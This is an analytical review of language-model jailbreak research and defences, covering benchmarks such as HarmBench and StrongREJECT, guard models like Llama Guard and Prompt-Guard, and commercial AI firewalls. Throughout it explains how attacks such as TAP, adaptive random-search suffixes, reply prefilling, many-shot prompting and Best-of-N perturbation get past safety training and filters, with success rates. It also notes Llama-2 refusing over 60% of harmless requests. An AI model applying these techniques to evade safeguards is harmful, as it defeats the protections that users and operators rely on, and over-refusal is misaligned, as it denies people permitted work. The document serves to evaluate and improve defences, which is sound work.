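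Comparing different developers' models weakens the claim further. TAP succeeded on 98% of requests with Vicuna-13B and 4% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, though both were small open models. Claude 3 Opus was among the most capable models in the table and the second hardest to jailbreak. Chao and colleagues credited the resistance of Llama 2 and the earlier Claude models to extensive safety training. Such training explains this pattern better than capability does.

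Earlier evidence had pointed the other way. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic tested models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Among models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the larger ones were harder to attack, while the other three types showed no trend with size. Size is only a rough guide to capability, but the study compared models trained in the same way. A narrower version of the company's claim is more defensible, since Wei and colleagues had shown that GPT-4 was vulnerable to a Base64 attack because it could read the encoding, which GPT-3.5 mostly could not.

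Robust Intelligence also said that small models without safety training could jailbreak the latest models. TAP's attacker, Vicuna-13B, was small, but it depended on GPT-4 to guide it. The results with weaker evaluators suggest that a small attacker on its own would have done much worse.

### Llama Guard

Developers who wanted to filter a chatbot's traffic in 2023 could use existing services for moderating online comments. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that these services were poorly suited because they enforced fixed policies, ran only on the seller's servers, and did not distinguish between a user asking for something harmful and a model supplying it.

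Llama Guard is a version of Llama-2-7B that Meta trained to classify conversations. Its input contains a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chat model's. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. An operator can use the probability that the first word is "unsafe" as a score and compare it with a threshold.

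Inan and colleagues built a small dataset from prompts that Anthropic had collected. They generated responses with one of Meta's models and had Meta's testers label 13,997 prompt-response pairs, using three quarters for training and the rest for testing. The six categories were violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. Some categories had few examples, with only 89 prompts about self-harm in the whole set.

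A customer may want to forbid some of these categories and allow others. To teach the model to follow the list in its input, the researchers removed the violated categories from some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". They reported that the model could also apply categories it had not seen in training.

They measured its accuracy with the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the filter flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item usually raises recall and reduces precision, and the area summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1. On Llama Guard's own test prompts, 48% of which were unsafe, random guessing would score about 0.48.

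Llama Guard scored 0.945 on those prompts, and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764. But the prompts came from the same collection as Llama Guard's training data, and the same team had labelled them. OpenAI's service also had no categories for weapons or drugs, and this difference in policy caused much of the gap. On OpenAI's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's service 0.856. On ToxicChat, a set of 10,000 samples from real use of chatbots, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's service 0.588.

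None of these tests included an attacker who adjusted prompts to get past Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues acknowledged that prompt injection might alter or bypass it, since it is a language model. They also acknowledged that nearly all of its training was in English. They mentioned jailbreaks as one reason for using guardrails but presented Llama Guard mainly as a better tool for content moderation. Their paper came out within days of TAP, so it is unlikely to have been a response to TAP.

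Chao and colleagues later tested more directly how well Llama Guard recognises jailbreaks. Three experts labelled 100 responses to harmful requests, about half of them jailbreaks. Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the other responses. GPT-4 missed 7% but wrongly flagged 16%. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the judge for PAIR's main results because they preferred undercounting jailbreaks to overcounting them, and because other researchers could run the same model.

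### TAP against Llama Guard

In the NeurIPS 2024 version of their paper, Mehrotra and colleagues added Llama Guard to each target as an output check. If Llama Guard classified a response as unsafe, the system returned a refusal instead. TAP sent all its attempts through this protected system and scored the responses, so its search could adapt to the filter as well as the model. The numbers of successful requests out of 50, as judged by GPT-4, were as follows.

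| Target model | TAP alone | TAP with Llama Guard added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 49 | 50 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 42 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 48 |
| PaLM 2 | 49 | 39 |
| Gemini Pro | 48 | 45 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 30 | 22 |

On GPT-4, the success rate fell from 90% to 84%, a difference of three requests that could easily be chance. The fall on Claude 3 Opus, from 60% to 44%, was larger but still inconclusive with so few requests. Only the fall on PaLM 2 was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. On three models the attack succeeded slightly more often with the filter in place, which shows how much the results vary between runs. The average over all nine models fell from 78% to 73%.

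Llama Guard made some attacks take more queries. The average rose from 16.2 to 50.0 on GPT-4o and from 22.5 to 33.9 on GPT-4 Turbo. An operator watching for repeated attempts would have had more chances to notice them.

A filter that catches about half of all jailbreaks offers little protection against an attack that can retry after being blocked. If Llama Guard catches 53% of jailbroken responses, as in Chao's sample, and TAP finds three different prompts that work on the model, the filter will block all three only about 15% of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

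Llama Guard may also have let some answers through because its policy didn't cover them. The 50 requests included several for fake news and one for a defamatory letter, and neither clearly fits any of its six standard categories. Chao and colleagues used a version with a seventh category for misinformation. If the TAP test used only the standard six, a different list might have stopped some of the answers that got through.

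Llama Guard appeared to work better against PAIR in the same test, but the fall in PAIR's success rate on GPT-4, from 60% to 39%, can't be credited to the filter alone because PAIR's query limit had apparently changed too. On Llama 2, PAIR now averaged 15.7 queries while failing on 96% of requests, so it must usually have given up after about 16 queries instead of 60. Its average was also below 16 on most of the other models.

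## 2024: shared benchmarks, adaptive attacks and attacks by repetition

Researchers who tested GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat used different requests, judges and numbers of tries, and published success rates ranging from 2% to 84%. In 2024, three teams released HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, shared benchmarks meant to make such results comparable. Other researchers showed that fixed tests still made models look safer than they were, because an attacker could adapt a simple method to each model or repeat a request thousands of times.

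### Why the scores of 2023 did not match

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, reviewed ten papers on jailbreaks and found that they used at least nine different evaluation methods. They also found that earlier work had overlooked the limit on how many tokens the target model may write in reply. Changing this limit could shift an attack success rate by up to 30%. The common check for refusal phrases would count a reply cut off before its refusal as a successful attack.

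The requests were often poor. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) reported in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that about 5% of the prompts in AdvBench, the set Zou and colleagues had built for GCG, ask for bomb-making instructions. One of the HarmBench researchers searched Google for answers to 20 AdvBench requests and found them for half.

Some scores also depended on many tries. PAP, an attack that uses a language model to make requests more persuasive, had a reported success rate of 92% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that this took ten restarts, and that the rate with one restart was 46%.

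A later experiment shows how much these choices matter. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests each. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A keyword check counted 144 of its 150 attempts as successes, but a judge model that also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing counted only 4. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

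The number of tries allowed could reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that hides it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They had also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole change.

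### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

HarmBench, released in February 2024, contains 510 harmful requests, 110 of which include an image. Another 100 come with background material, such as a profile of the person to be deceived, so their answers are nearly impossible to find with a search engine. Researchers may not tune an attack or a defence on the 410 requests reserved for testing. Every target model writes up to 512 tokens, and the same classifier judges most of the replies.

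Mazeika and colleagues used the benchmark to compare 18 attacks on 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked well on all of them. Robustness did not depend on size within a family of models, but it differed greatly between families. This suggests that training matters much more than size, and it fits poorly with Robust Intelligence's claim that more capable models are easier to break.

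*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) followed about two months later. It paired each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, so that a model could not score well by refusing everything. It also archived the attack prompts, which earlier researchers had often withheld. Anyone with a new defence could then test it against the same attacks.

To choose a judge, they asked three experts to label 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, and added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. The six candidate judges compared with the experts as follows.

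| Judge | Agreement with experts | Wrongly counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B as the judge because anyone can download it and its behaviour will not change without notice, as GPT-4's might. With this judge and a new set of requests, GCG succeeded on 3% of requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, and PAIR on none. Against GPT-4, GCG succeeded on 4% and PAIR on 34%.

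The benchmark also compared older defences by replaying prompts that had worked on unprotected models. With Vicuna-13B, the perplexity filter left PAIR's success rate unchanged at 69%, SmoothLLM reduced it to 55%, and erase-and-check, with Llama Guard as its filter, to zero. The researchers warn that these static tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

Llama-2-7B-Chat refused more than 60% of the harmless requests without any added defence, while Vicuna refused 9%. Part of Llama 2's strong record against jailbreaks may therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse any request on a sensitive topic.

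These benchmarks made comparisons easier but did not produce a single standard. JailbreakBench limits responses to 150 tokens by default, less than a third of HarmBench's limit. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, still found three definitions of the attack success rate in use. One averages over all tries, another counts a request as answered if any try succeeds, and the third counts it if any variant of the attack succeeds.

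### Jailbreaks that produce useless answers

The third benchmark, StrongREJECT, measures whether a jailbreak gets the attacker any useful information. Its 313 requests have answers that can be checked against facts, and someone with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

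(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The two ratings run from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A vague but plausible reply that gets 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing therefore scores (0.25 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.5. An incoherent reply scores close to zero, like a refusal.

Souly and colleagues compared their judge with seven alternatives on 1,361 replies that five people had rated. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overrated the replies by 0.48 on average and the judge prompt used in PAIR by 0.15. The StrongREJECT judge overrated them by only 0.01. Its designers ran this test, but HarmBench's classifier, which another team had built, did almost as well. (It had many more false positives in the JailbreakBench comparison, so a judge that works on one collection of replies may be less reliable on another.)

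The researchers then tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B. Most produced poor answers, and they usually scored far lower than in the papers that introduced them. PAIR and PAP, which both use a language model to write the prompts, were the most effective. An attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have scored at least 0.95 on every model.

To find out why so many jailbreaks scored badly, Souly and colleagues separated a model's willingness to answer from its ability to answer well. They first sent the jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin would answer with or without a jailbreak, so any fall in its score had to come from the jailbreak making its answers worse. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores most.

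They then applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions and tested GPT-4o on them. The pattern was the same, and accuracy tended to fall most with the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals. A request in an unusual encoding, for example, may get past safety training but also be harder for the model to understand. The tendency did not hold for all 37 methods, since PAIR and PAP prevented refusals and still obtained good answers.

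HarmBench is designed to count an attack as successful if the model attempts the harmful task, regardless of the quality of its answer. Malicious software that doesn't work still counts. This is the right measure for judging whether safety training withstood the attack. StrongREJECT's score is a better guide to how much an attacker gains, but a weak model may look safe on it simply because it lacks the knowledge to give a useful answer.

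### Training a model against GCG

Alongside HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, a way of training a model to resist jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues had tried to train models to resist them in 2023 with a fixed set of human-written prompts, but got almost no protection. Training on fresh GCG attacks was the obvious improvement, but GCG took about 20 minutes to make a single prompt.

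R2D2 saves time by improving old attacks instead of starting again. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. Before each update to the model, it takes eight of them and runs five more steps of GCG on each, so that the attacks keep up with the model as it changes. The update then reduces the sum of two losses (and a third that preserves ordinary conversation):

−log(1 − p(harmful opening | x)) − log p(refusal | x),

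where x is an attack prompt. The first term penalises the model for making the harmful opening likely, and the second for making a refusal unlikely. Every 50 updates, the method resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The whole process took 16 hours on eight data-centre graphics processors.

GCG succeeded only 5.9% of the time on the resulting 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 31.8% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, against 6.5 for a similar model without this training. But the protection was weaker against attacks that did not resemble GCG, such as TAP, which still succeeded 61% of the time.

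### Adapting simple attacks to each model

In a paper first published in April 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues argued that a fair test must adapt the attack to the model. They built their attacks from a few simple components, changing the combination for each model but keeping it the same across requests.

The researchers began with a hand-written template into which any request could be inserted. If the template failed, they added a 25-token suffix and improved it by random search. At each step, the search changes a few neighbouring tokens and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a word such as "Sure". This requires the probabilities of the reply's first token, but no gradients or weights. OpenAI had made such probabilities available to customers in December 2023. To save time on difficult requests, the researchers started from a suffix that had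 worked on an easier one.

The table shows how often each stage succeeded on 50 AdvBench requests, according to GPT-4.

| Target model | Template alone | With random search | Starting from an earlier suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B (Google) | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, standard template | 0% | little improvement | not reported |
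| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | not reported | 100% |

PAIR and TAP had success rates of 10% and 4% on the same Llama 2 model. The GPT-4o results show that a fixed test can be misleading, since anyone who tried only the standard template would have concluded that the model was safe from this kind of attack.

In another example, the standard template succeeded on 12% of requests against R2D2, even with random search and an earlier suffix. The researchers reasoned that R2D2's training had covered only one form of attack, a request followed by a suffix, so they switched to a template containing an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate. The new template succeeded on 90% of requests, and on 100% with random search.

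Anthropic did not reveal token probabilities, so random search would not work on its Claude models. However, its service let customers write the first words of the model's reply. The researchers combined this feature with their template and reached a 100% success rate on every Claude model they tested, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any search. Claude 2.1 needed as many as 100 restarts, and GPT-4 wrongly counted several of that model's replies as jailbreaks. The result agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply.

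Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% on 50 requests, with several restarts allowed and GPT-4 as the judge, does not mean that every answer would have helped an attacker. On JailbreakBench, which has 100 requests and a stricter judge, their method scored 90% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 78% on GPT-4. These scores were still far higher than those of the other attacks in the benchmark, although the three researchers had helped to build JailbreakBench.

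Researchers concluded that testing with even a large set of static attacks, such as HarmBench's, can make a model look much more robust than it is. But adaptive attacks are harder to compare, because a high score may reflect the attacker's skill and persistence as much as the model's weakness. As a compromise, JailbreakBench fixed the requests and the judge but let researchers design any attack they liked.

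### Many-shot prompting

Most of the attacks described so far use a single prompt of moderate length, so a filter that checks one message at a time receives the whole attack. Three other methods are harder for such a filter to catch because they rely on very long prompts, many attempts or several turns of conversation.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, published on 2 April 2024, describes a jailbreak that uses a long prompt. The attacker fills the prompt with hundreds of examples of a model answering harmful questions, then adds a new question, and the model continues the pattern. At the start of 2023, models could process only about 4,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long essay and too few for hundreds of examples. Within a year, some could process 10 million.

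*Many Shot Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the attack became more effective as the number of examples grew, following a power law up to hundreds of examples. Rylan Schaeffer, one of the researchers, notes that models often learn from harmless examples at a similar rate. This makes the attack difficult to remove, because learning from examples in a prompt is part of what makes language models useful. When the researchers trained models to resist the attack, an attacker needed more examples, but the success rate still rose in the same way as examples were added.

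Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. An external filter could do the same, but it would have to read the entire prompt, and a small guard model may not be able to read as much text as the model it protects. Anthropic told other developers about the attack before publishing it and said it had added protections to its own systems.

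### Multi-turn conversation

An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. The attacker might start with a harmless question and make each following message slightly more specific, or divide a forbidden request into parts that mean little separately. Mia and colleagues describe automated versions of both approaches. Jigsaw Puzzles splits a harmful request into pieces and has the model put them back together. TROJail trains an attacker model with rewards for both the final result and progress along the way.

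To catch an attack spread over several turns, a filter has to check the whole conversation, which takes more computation with each turn. It is harder still to decide when a series of legitimate questions becomes an attack, because a chemistry student and an attacker may begin with the same questions.

The 2024 comparisons provide little evidence about this weakness. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose methods that did not need a conversation, and the JailbreakBench attacks each produced a single final prompt. Even in 2026, Luo and Han limited their comparison of 19 attacks and 15 defences to single messages. Mia and colleagues class both methods as attacks on a model's planning and reasoning, and note that several attacks in this group have had little testing against defences.

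### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N is the simplest of the three methods. A program makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request, sends it, and repeats this until the model answers or the program has used up its N tries. The changes don't depend on earlier refusals. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that, within 10,000 tries, the method succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini.

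Most successes took far fewer tries. With 100 tries, the attack reached a success rate of 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where it cost $9. People checked every reply the judge model marked as a jailbreak and counted it as a success if it contained any relevant information, even if the answer was incomplete.

The success rate (ASR) rose with the number of tries N according to

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b),

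where a and b are constants fitted to each model. The two published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000, give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. The curve through these points predicts 75% at 6,000 tries, very close to the 74% that the paper reports. It also predicts 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000, so each tenfold increase in effort brings a smaller gain.

A developer can use this law to estimate a larger attack's success rate from the results of a smaller one. Forecasts based on the first 1,000 text prompts missed the success rate at 10,000 by an average of 4.4 percentage points. They tended to be too low for the most vulnerable models, which is the more dangerous error. *Escaping Alignment* disputes that the results follow a clean power law, so forecasts far beyond the tested range may be unreliable.

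The random changes matter more than the repetition. After 500 tries, altered text requests had succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as identical ones on three leading models. Luo and Han also found that repetition alone helped little against GPT-4o. Sending the plain request up to 5 times succeeded on 7% of requests, and sending it up to 80 times succeeded on only 11%. Repetition worked better on older models, which refused less consistently. With Vicuna, the same increase raised the success rate from 58% to 98%, compared with 75% for TAP with an equal number of queries.

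*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that a Best-of-N score means little unless the tries really differ. It recommends reporting the number of distinct model replies as a share of N.

Each success depends largely on luck. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. Testers who try a reported jailbreak once and get a refusal therefore cannot conclude that the developer has fixed it.

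Best-of-N also combines well with other attacks. Adding many-shot examples reduced the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. Against versions of GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 56% of requests with random changes to images and 71% with random changes to speech, using up to 7,200 tries. A firewall that inspects only text would miss a request contained in an image.

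The experiment is less informative about AI firewalls, because the researchers switched off the optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models. Best-of-N is also easy to notice when an operator looks at an account's messages together, since they would include hundreds of misspelt versions of the same forbidden request. A filter that checks each message separately has to judge every one correctly.

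### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers were the best-known attempt in 2024 to train models to resist jailbreaks without training them against particular attacks. They change a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and choosing a token), whereas ordinary safety training teaches the model to write a refusal. Circuit-breaker training pushes the internal activity away from its usual pattern on harmful text, so that the model can no longer continue sensibly, and keeps it nearly the same on harmless text.

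R2D2 learned to recognise one form of attack. In principle, a circuit breaker avoids this weakness because it responds to the harmful content, however the attacker asked for it. It should also work after the model has begun to answer, which would help against attacks that force the model to begin by agreeing.

With 10,000 tries per request, Best-of-N succeeded on 52% of requests to a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, compared with 94% for Llama 3.1 8B without them. It also reached 67% on Cygnet, a commercial model from the security company Gray Swan that combined circuit breakers with other, undisclosed defences, although the researchers had to adjust the instructions the model received before each request.

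Nearly half the requests still failed after 10,000 tries, so the defence made a real difference. But it did not eliminate the chance of a harmful answer, and an attack that is easy to repeat can succeed even if each try has only a small chance of working.

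## 2023 to 2026: how attack research fed a commercial firewall, and how such products test

Robust Intelligence, whose researchers helped create TAP, said it attacked language models itself and used the prompts that worked to improve its AI Firewall. Cisco bought the company in 2024 and built its technology into the AI Defense product. Robust Intelligence outlined how its attack research fed into the firewall, but it published no figures for how many attacks the firewall stopped. Researchers and competitors have measured several other filters, with results ranging from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

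### From attack to detector

Robust Intelligence sold two linked products. AI Validation tested a customer's model, and AI Firewall filtered the traffic to and from it. According to the company, the customer specified where AI Validation could reach the model. The software then sent automated attacks, identified the kinds that succeeded and recommended protections against them. Customers with both products could add those protections to the firewall "with a click", according to a 2024 press release on PR Newswire.

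Testing each customer's model separately made sense because fine-tuning can introduce new security risks. Warner writes that the company's first pilot for a generative-AI customer led it to discover that businesses were creating these risks by fine-tuning existing models to make them cheaper or more accurate. In an extreme case, Qi and colleagues had shown that training on only 100 harmful examples removed most of Llama 2's refusals.

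The company did not explain how a test result changed a detector. Suppose a model is vulnerable to role play but resists other attacks. The firewall could flag role play more readily and leave its other thresholds unchanged. If 5% of harmless messages involve role play, and the stricter threshold raises the false-positive rate on those messages from 1% to 4%, the overall rate rises by only 0.15 percentage points. Applying the same strictness to every message would raise it by 3 points. This tailoring would help only with weaknesses that AI Validation had found, since it could not recommend protection against those it had missed.

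The detectors also changed over time. Robust Intelligence's product page, *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall*, lists two main sources of new material: algorithmic red teaming, for which it names TAP and GCG, and a feed of jailbreaks and prompt injections collected from open and closed sources. The company combined these with its own list of forbidden categories to generate examples of failures automatically, and used them to update the detectors.

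Only part of the route from attack research to the commercial firewall is documented. Robust Intelligence's researchers published TAP, and the company used it to sell the firewall. In its December 2023 announcement, Robust Intelligence said it saw no obvious way to fix the underlying weakness in language models. It advised companies to check inputs and outputs in real time, using the latest attack research.

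The claim that TAP improved the firewall comes only from the company. Its product page promises "the greatest performance of any guardrail offering" but gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. TAP's success rate against the firewall before and after an update would help support the claim. Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP against Meta's Llama Guard, not the company's firewall. Any improvement might also have been narrow, because a detector trained on prompts from earlier TAP runs may miss those from a new one.

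The company also mentioned its work with NIST, the US standards agency, in describing its platform. It noted in a footnote that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products under that programme.

### The sale to Cisco

Cisco announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence on 26 August 2024 without giving a price. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) reported that Cisco had invested in the company a couple of years earlier. The press release about F5, an application-security company that had begun offering the AI Firewall, had also listed Cisco among the companies that trusted Robust Intelligence.

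Warner puts Cisco's bid at $400 million and says that Singer had received three other offers. Sequoia, which published Warner's account, was an investor and had an interest in presenting the sale as a success. Cisco (2024) said it had completed the deal by 24 September, but another Cisco page gives October.

According to Warner, Singer sold his company because language models were spreading faster than it could grow. Cisco planned to build the technology into its existing network and security products. Much of a large company's traffic already passes through Cisco's equipment, so a firewall built into it could inspect more of that traffic.

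AI Defense launched in January 2025. Cloud Communications' *Cisco Redefines Security for the Agentic Era with AI Defense Expansion* lists later additions, including automated attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation and checks on agents (models that use other software to carry out tasks). According to CIO Influence, AI Defense also integrates with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, the toolkit that Robust Intelligence had told its clients to avoid in 2023. F5 now sells AI Guardrails, which Red Hat describes as powered by Calypso AI, another firewall company.

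Cisco's main argument for automated testing is that manual testing is slow. In a presentation, Cisco (2025) says that manual red teaming takes 7 to 15 weeks for one model, and that companies should repeat the tests whenever they modify the model. Cisco does not say how it arrived at those figures.

### The DeepSeek R1 test

In the month that AI Defense launched, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, including Singer, published a security test of R1 on 31 January (date inferred from Fortune, 2025).

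The researchers randomly chose 50 of HarmBench's 400 text requests and ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on each. They set the model's temperature to zero, which makes its responses easier to reproduce, and used both software and people to check the results. The algorithm got the model to answer all 50 requests. Cisco put the total cost at less than $50.

The 50 items in the test were harmful requests, and the algorithm searched for a jailbreak for each one. Fortune incorrectly reported that the researchers had used 50 common jailbreak prompts, which would have been a much weaker test.

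SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reported that, among the other models in the comparison, the attack succeeded on 26% of requests with OpenAI's o1-preview and on 36% to 96% with the rest. Capacity attributes the 36% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Futurism attributes the 96% to Meta's Llama 3.1.

A sample of 50 requests is large enough to support the main finding, because 50 successes out of 50 would have been unlikely if the attack worked on fewer than about 94% of HarmBench's requests. The sample is too small to rank models with similar scores. Llama 3.1's 96% means 48 successes, only two fewer than R1, and o1-preview and Claude differed by five.

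Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs), might have damaged R1's safety. Cisco's comparison of models does not support this. OpenAI's o1-preview is also a reasoning model and had the lowest attack success rate, while Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. DeepSeek may instead have put less work into safety training.

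The scores also come from a single attack. Cisco did not name the algorithm or say how many attempts it made per request. Andriushchenko and colleagues had reached 100% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a different method and different requests, so Cisco's 36% is not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

The test nevertheless gives a company good reason not to rely on R1's own refusals. Cisco went further, saying that the result "reaffirms the importance of enterprises using third-party guardrails". But the researchers did not report putting a firewall in front of R1, so the test does not show how many of the 50 attacks AI Defense would have stopped. To find out, they would have had to run the algorithm through the firewall, let it adapt to what the firewall blocked, and measure the false-positive rate on ordinary messages. Even a perfect firewall would not stop people from jailbreaking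 their own copies of R1, whose weights are public.

Cisco made a similar argument in 2026 after testing 15 models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Cisco's researchers concluded that companies needed protection outside the model because no model could withstand repeated attempts. Cisco intended the findings to inform AI Defense. There is little doubt that the models are weak. *Security Stress Test*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers defeated the safeguards of a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% to 100% of the time. But a filter outside the model may also have weaknesses, which only testing the filter can reveal.

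### Competitors and the size of the market

By early 2026, large security companies such as Akamai, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point were offering protection for language models alongside their older products. TechTarget also lists specialists, including Lakera, HiddenLayer and CalypsoAI. The industry had not settled on a name for these products.

Analysts also disagreed on how much customers were spending. IT-Harvest, a research firm, valued the market at $30 million and expected it to double in 2026. Another firm, 360iResearch, estimated $260 million for 2025 and forecast almost $800 million for 2032, or growth of about 17% a year. If Warner's figure is right, Cisco paid more for Robust Intelligence than either firm thought all customers spent on AI firewalls in a year.

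When Cloudflare announced its Firewall for AI in March 2024, the part that would inspect prompts for injections was still in development, according to Molteni in *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI*. Customers could already limit the rate of requests and scan responses for data such as credit card numbers.

Cloudflare later added Meta's Llama Guard 3, which checks prompts against 13 categories of unsafe content. Radwan and Deschamps explain in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that the firewall runs its detectors in parallel, so an extra one adds no delay unless it is the slowest. The product was still in beta when they wrote. Cloudflare expected to add detection of jailbreaks and prompt injections within weeks, and planned to add control over the model's responses later.

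Cloudflare's choice shows why tests of open guard models matter to buyers of commercial firewalls. The firewall may contain one.

### Meta's Prompt-Guard

In July 2024 Meta released Prompt-Guard-86M, a small open model for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections. Within days, Robust Intelligence had found a way to bypass it. Prompt-Guard flagged all 450 harmful prompts the company tested, but only one after a simple, automatic change to the text. The company's *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (2024) reports that the change didn't have to be tuned for each prompt and that Meta was working on a fix.

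Robust Intelligence sold a competing filter, so the test was not independent. But anyone could download the model and repeat the test, and the result is too large to be due to chance.

The original score of 100% is as doubtful as the later one of 0.2%. None of the 450 prompts was harmless, so a filter that flagged everything would also have scored 100%, and Prompt-Guard may have come close to doing so. *PromptShield* (2025), an academic paper on a rival detector, notes that Prompt-Guard labelled harmless inputs such as "hello!" as injections. Prompt-Guard's developers told the researchers that the model's "jailbreak" label was closer to the usual meaning of prompt injection, so *PromptShield* used only that label. Robust Intelligence had counted either label as a detection.

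Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in 2025. SpecterOps' *Tokenization Confusion* (2025) describes it as having a single label for malicious prompts. The documentation for dtx, a testing tool, lists fewer false positives and better resistance to altered text among its improvements, but gives no measurements.

### Six filters and two kinds of evasion

Prompt-Guard was not unusually fragile. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested it and five other filters on 78 jailbreaks and 476 prompt injections. Anyone could download four of the six, which came from Meta, Protect AI and Vijil. NVIDIA supplied the fifth, and the sixth was Azure Prompt Shield, Microsoft's commercial service. Some of the researchers worked for Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses.

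They first measured how many unaltered attacks each filter missed, then applied twelve simple alterations to the text. Software can make these alterations instantly, and an attacker only needs to be able to send the filter a message. The table shows the share of attacks each filter missed, and the columns marked "altered" give the average over the twelve alterations.

| Filter | Jailbreaks, unaltered | Jailbreaks, altered | Injections, unaltered | Injections, altered |
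|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 10% | 60% | 41% | 72% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 1% | 51% | 62% | 77% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | not tested | not tested | 16% | 20% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0% | 73% | 0.2% | 70% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0% | 92% | 1% | 88% |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guard | 13% | 73% | not tested | not tested |

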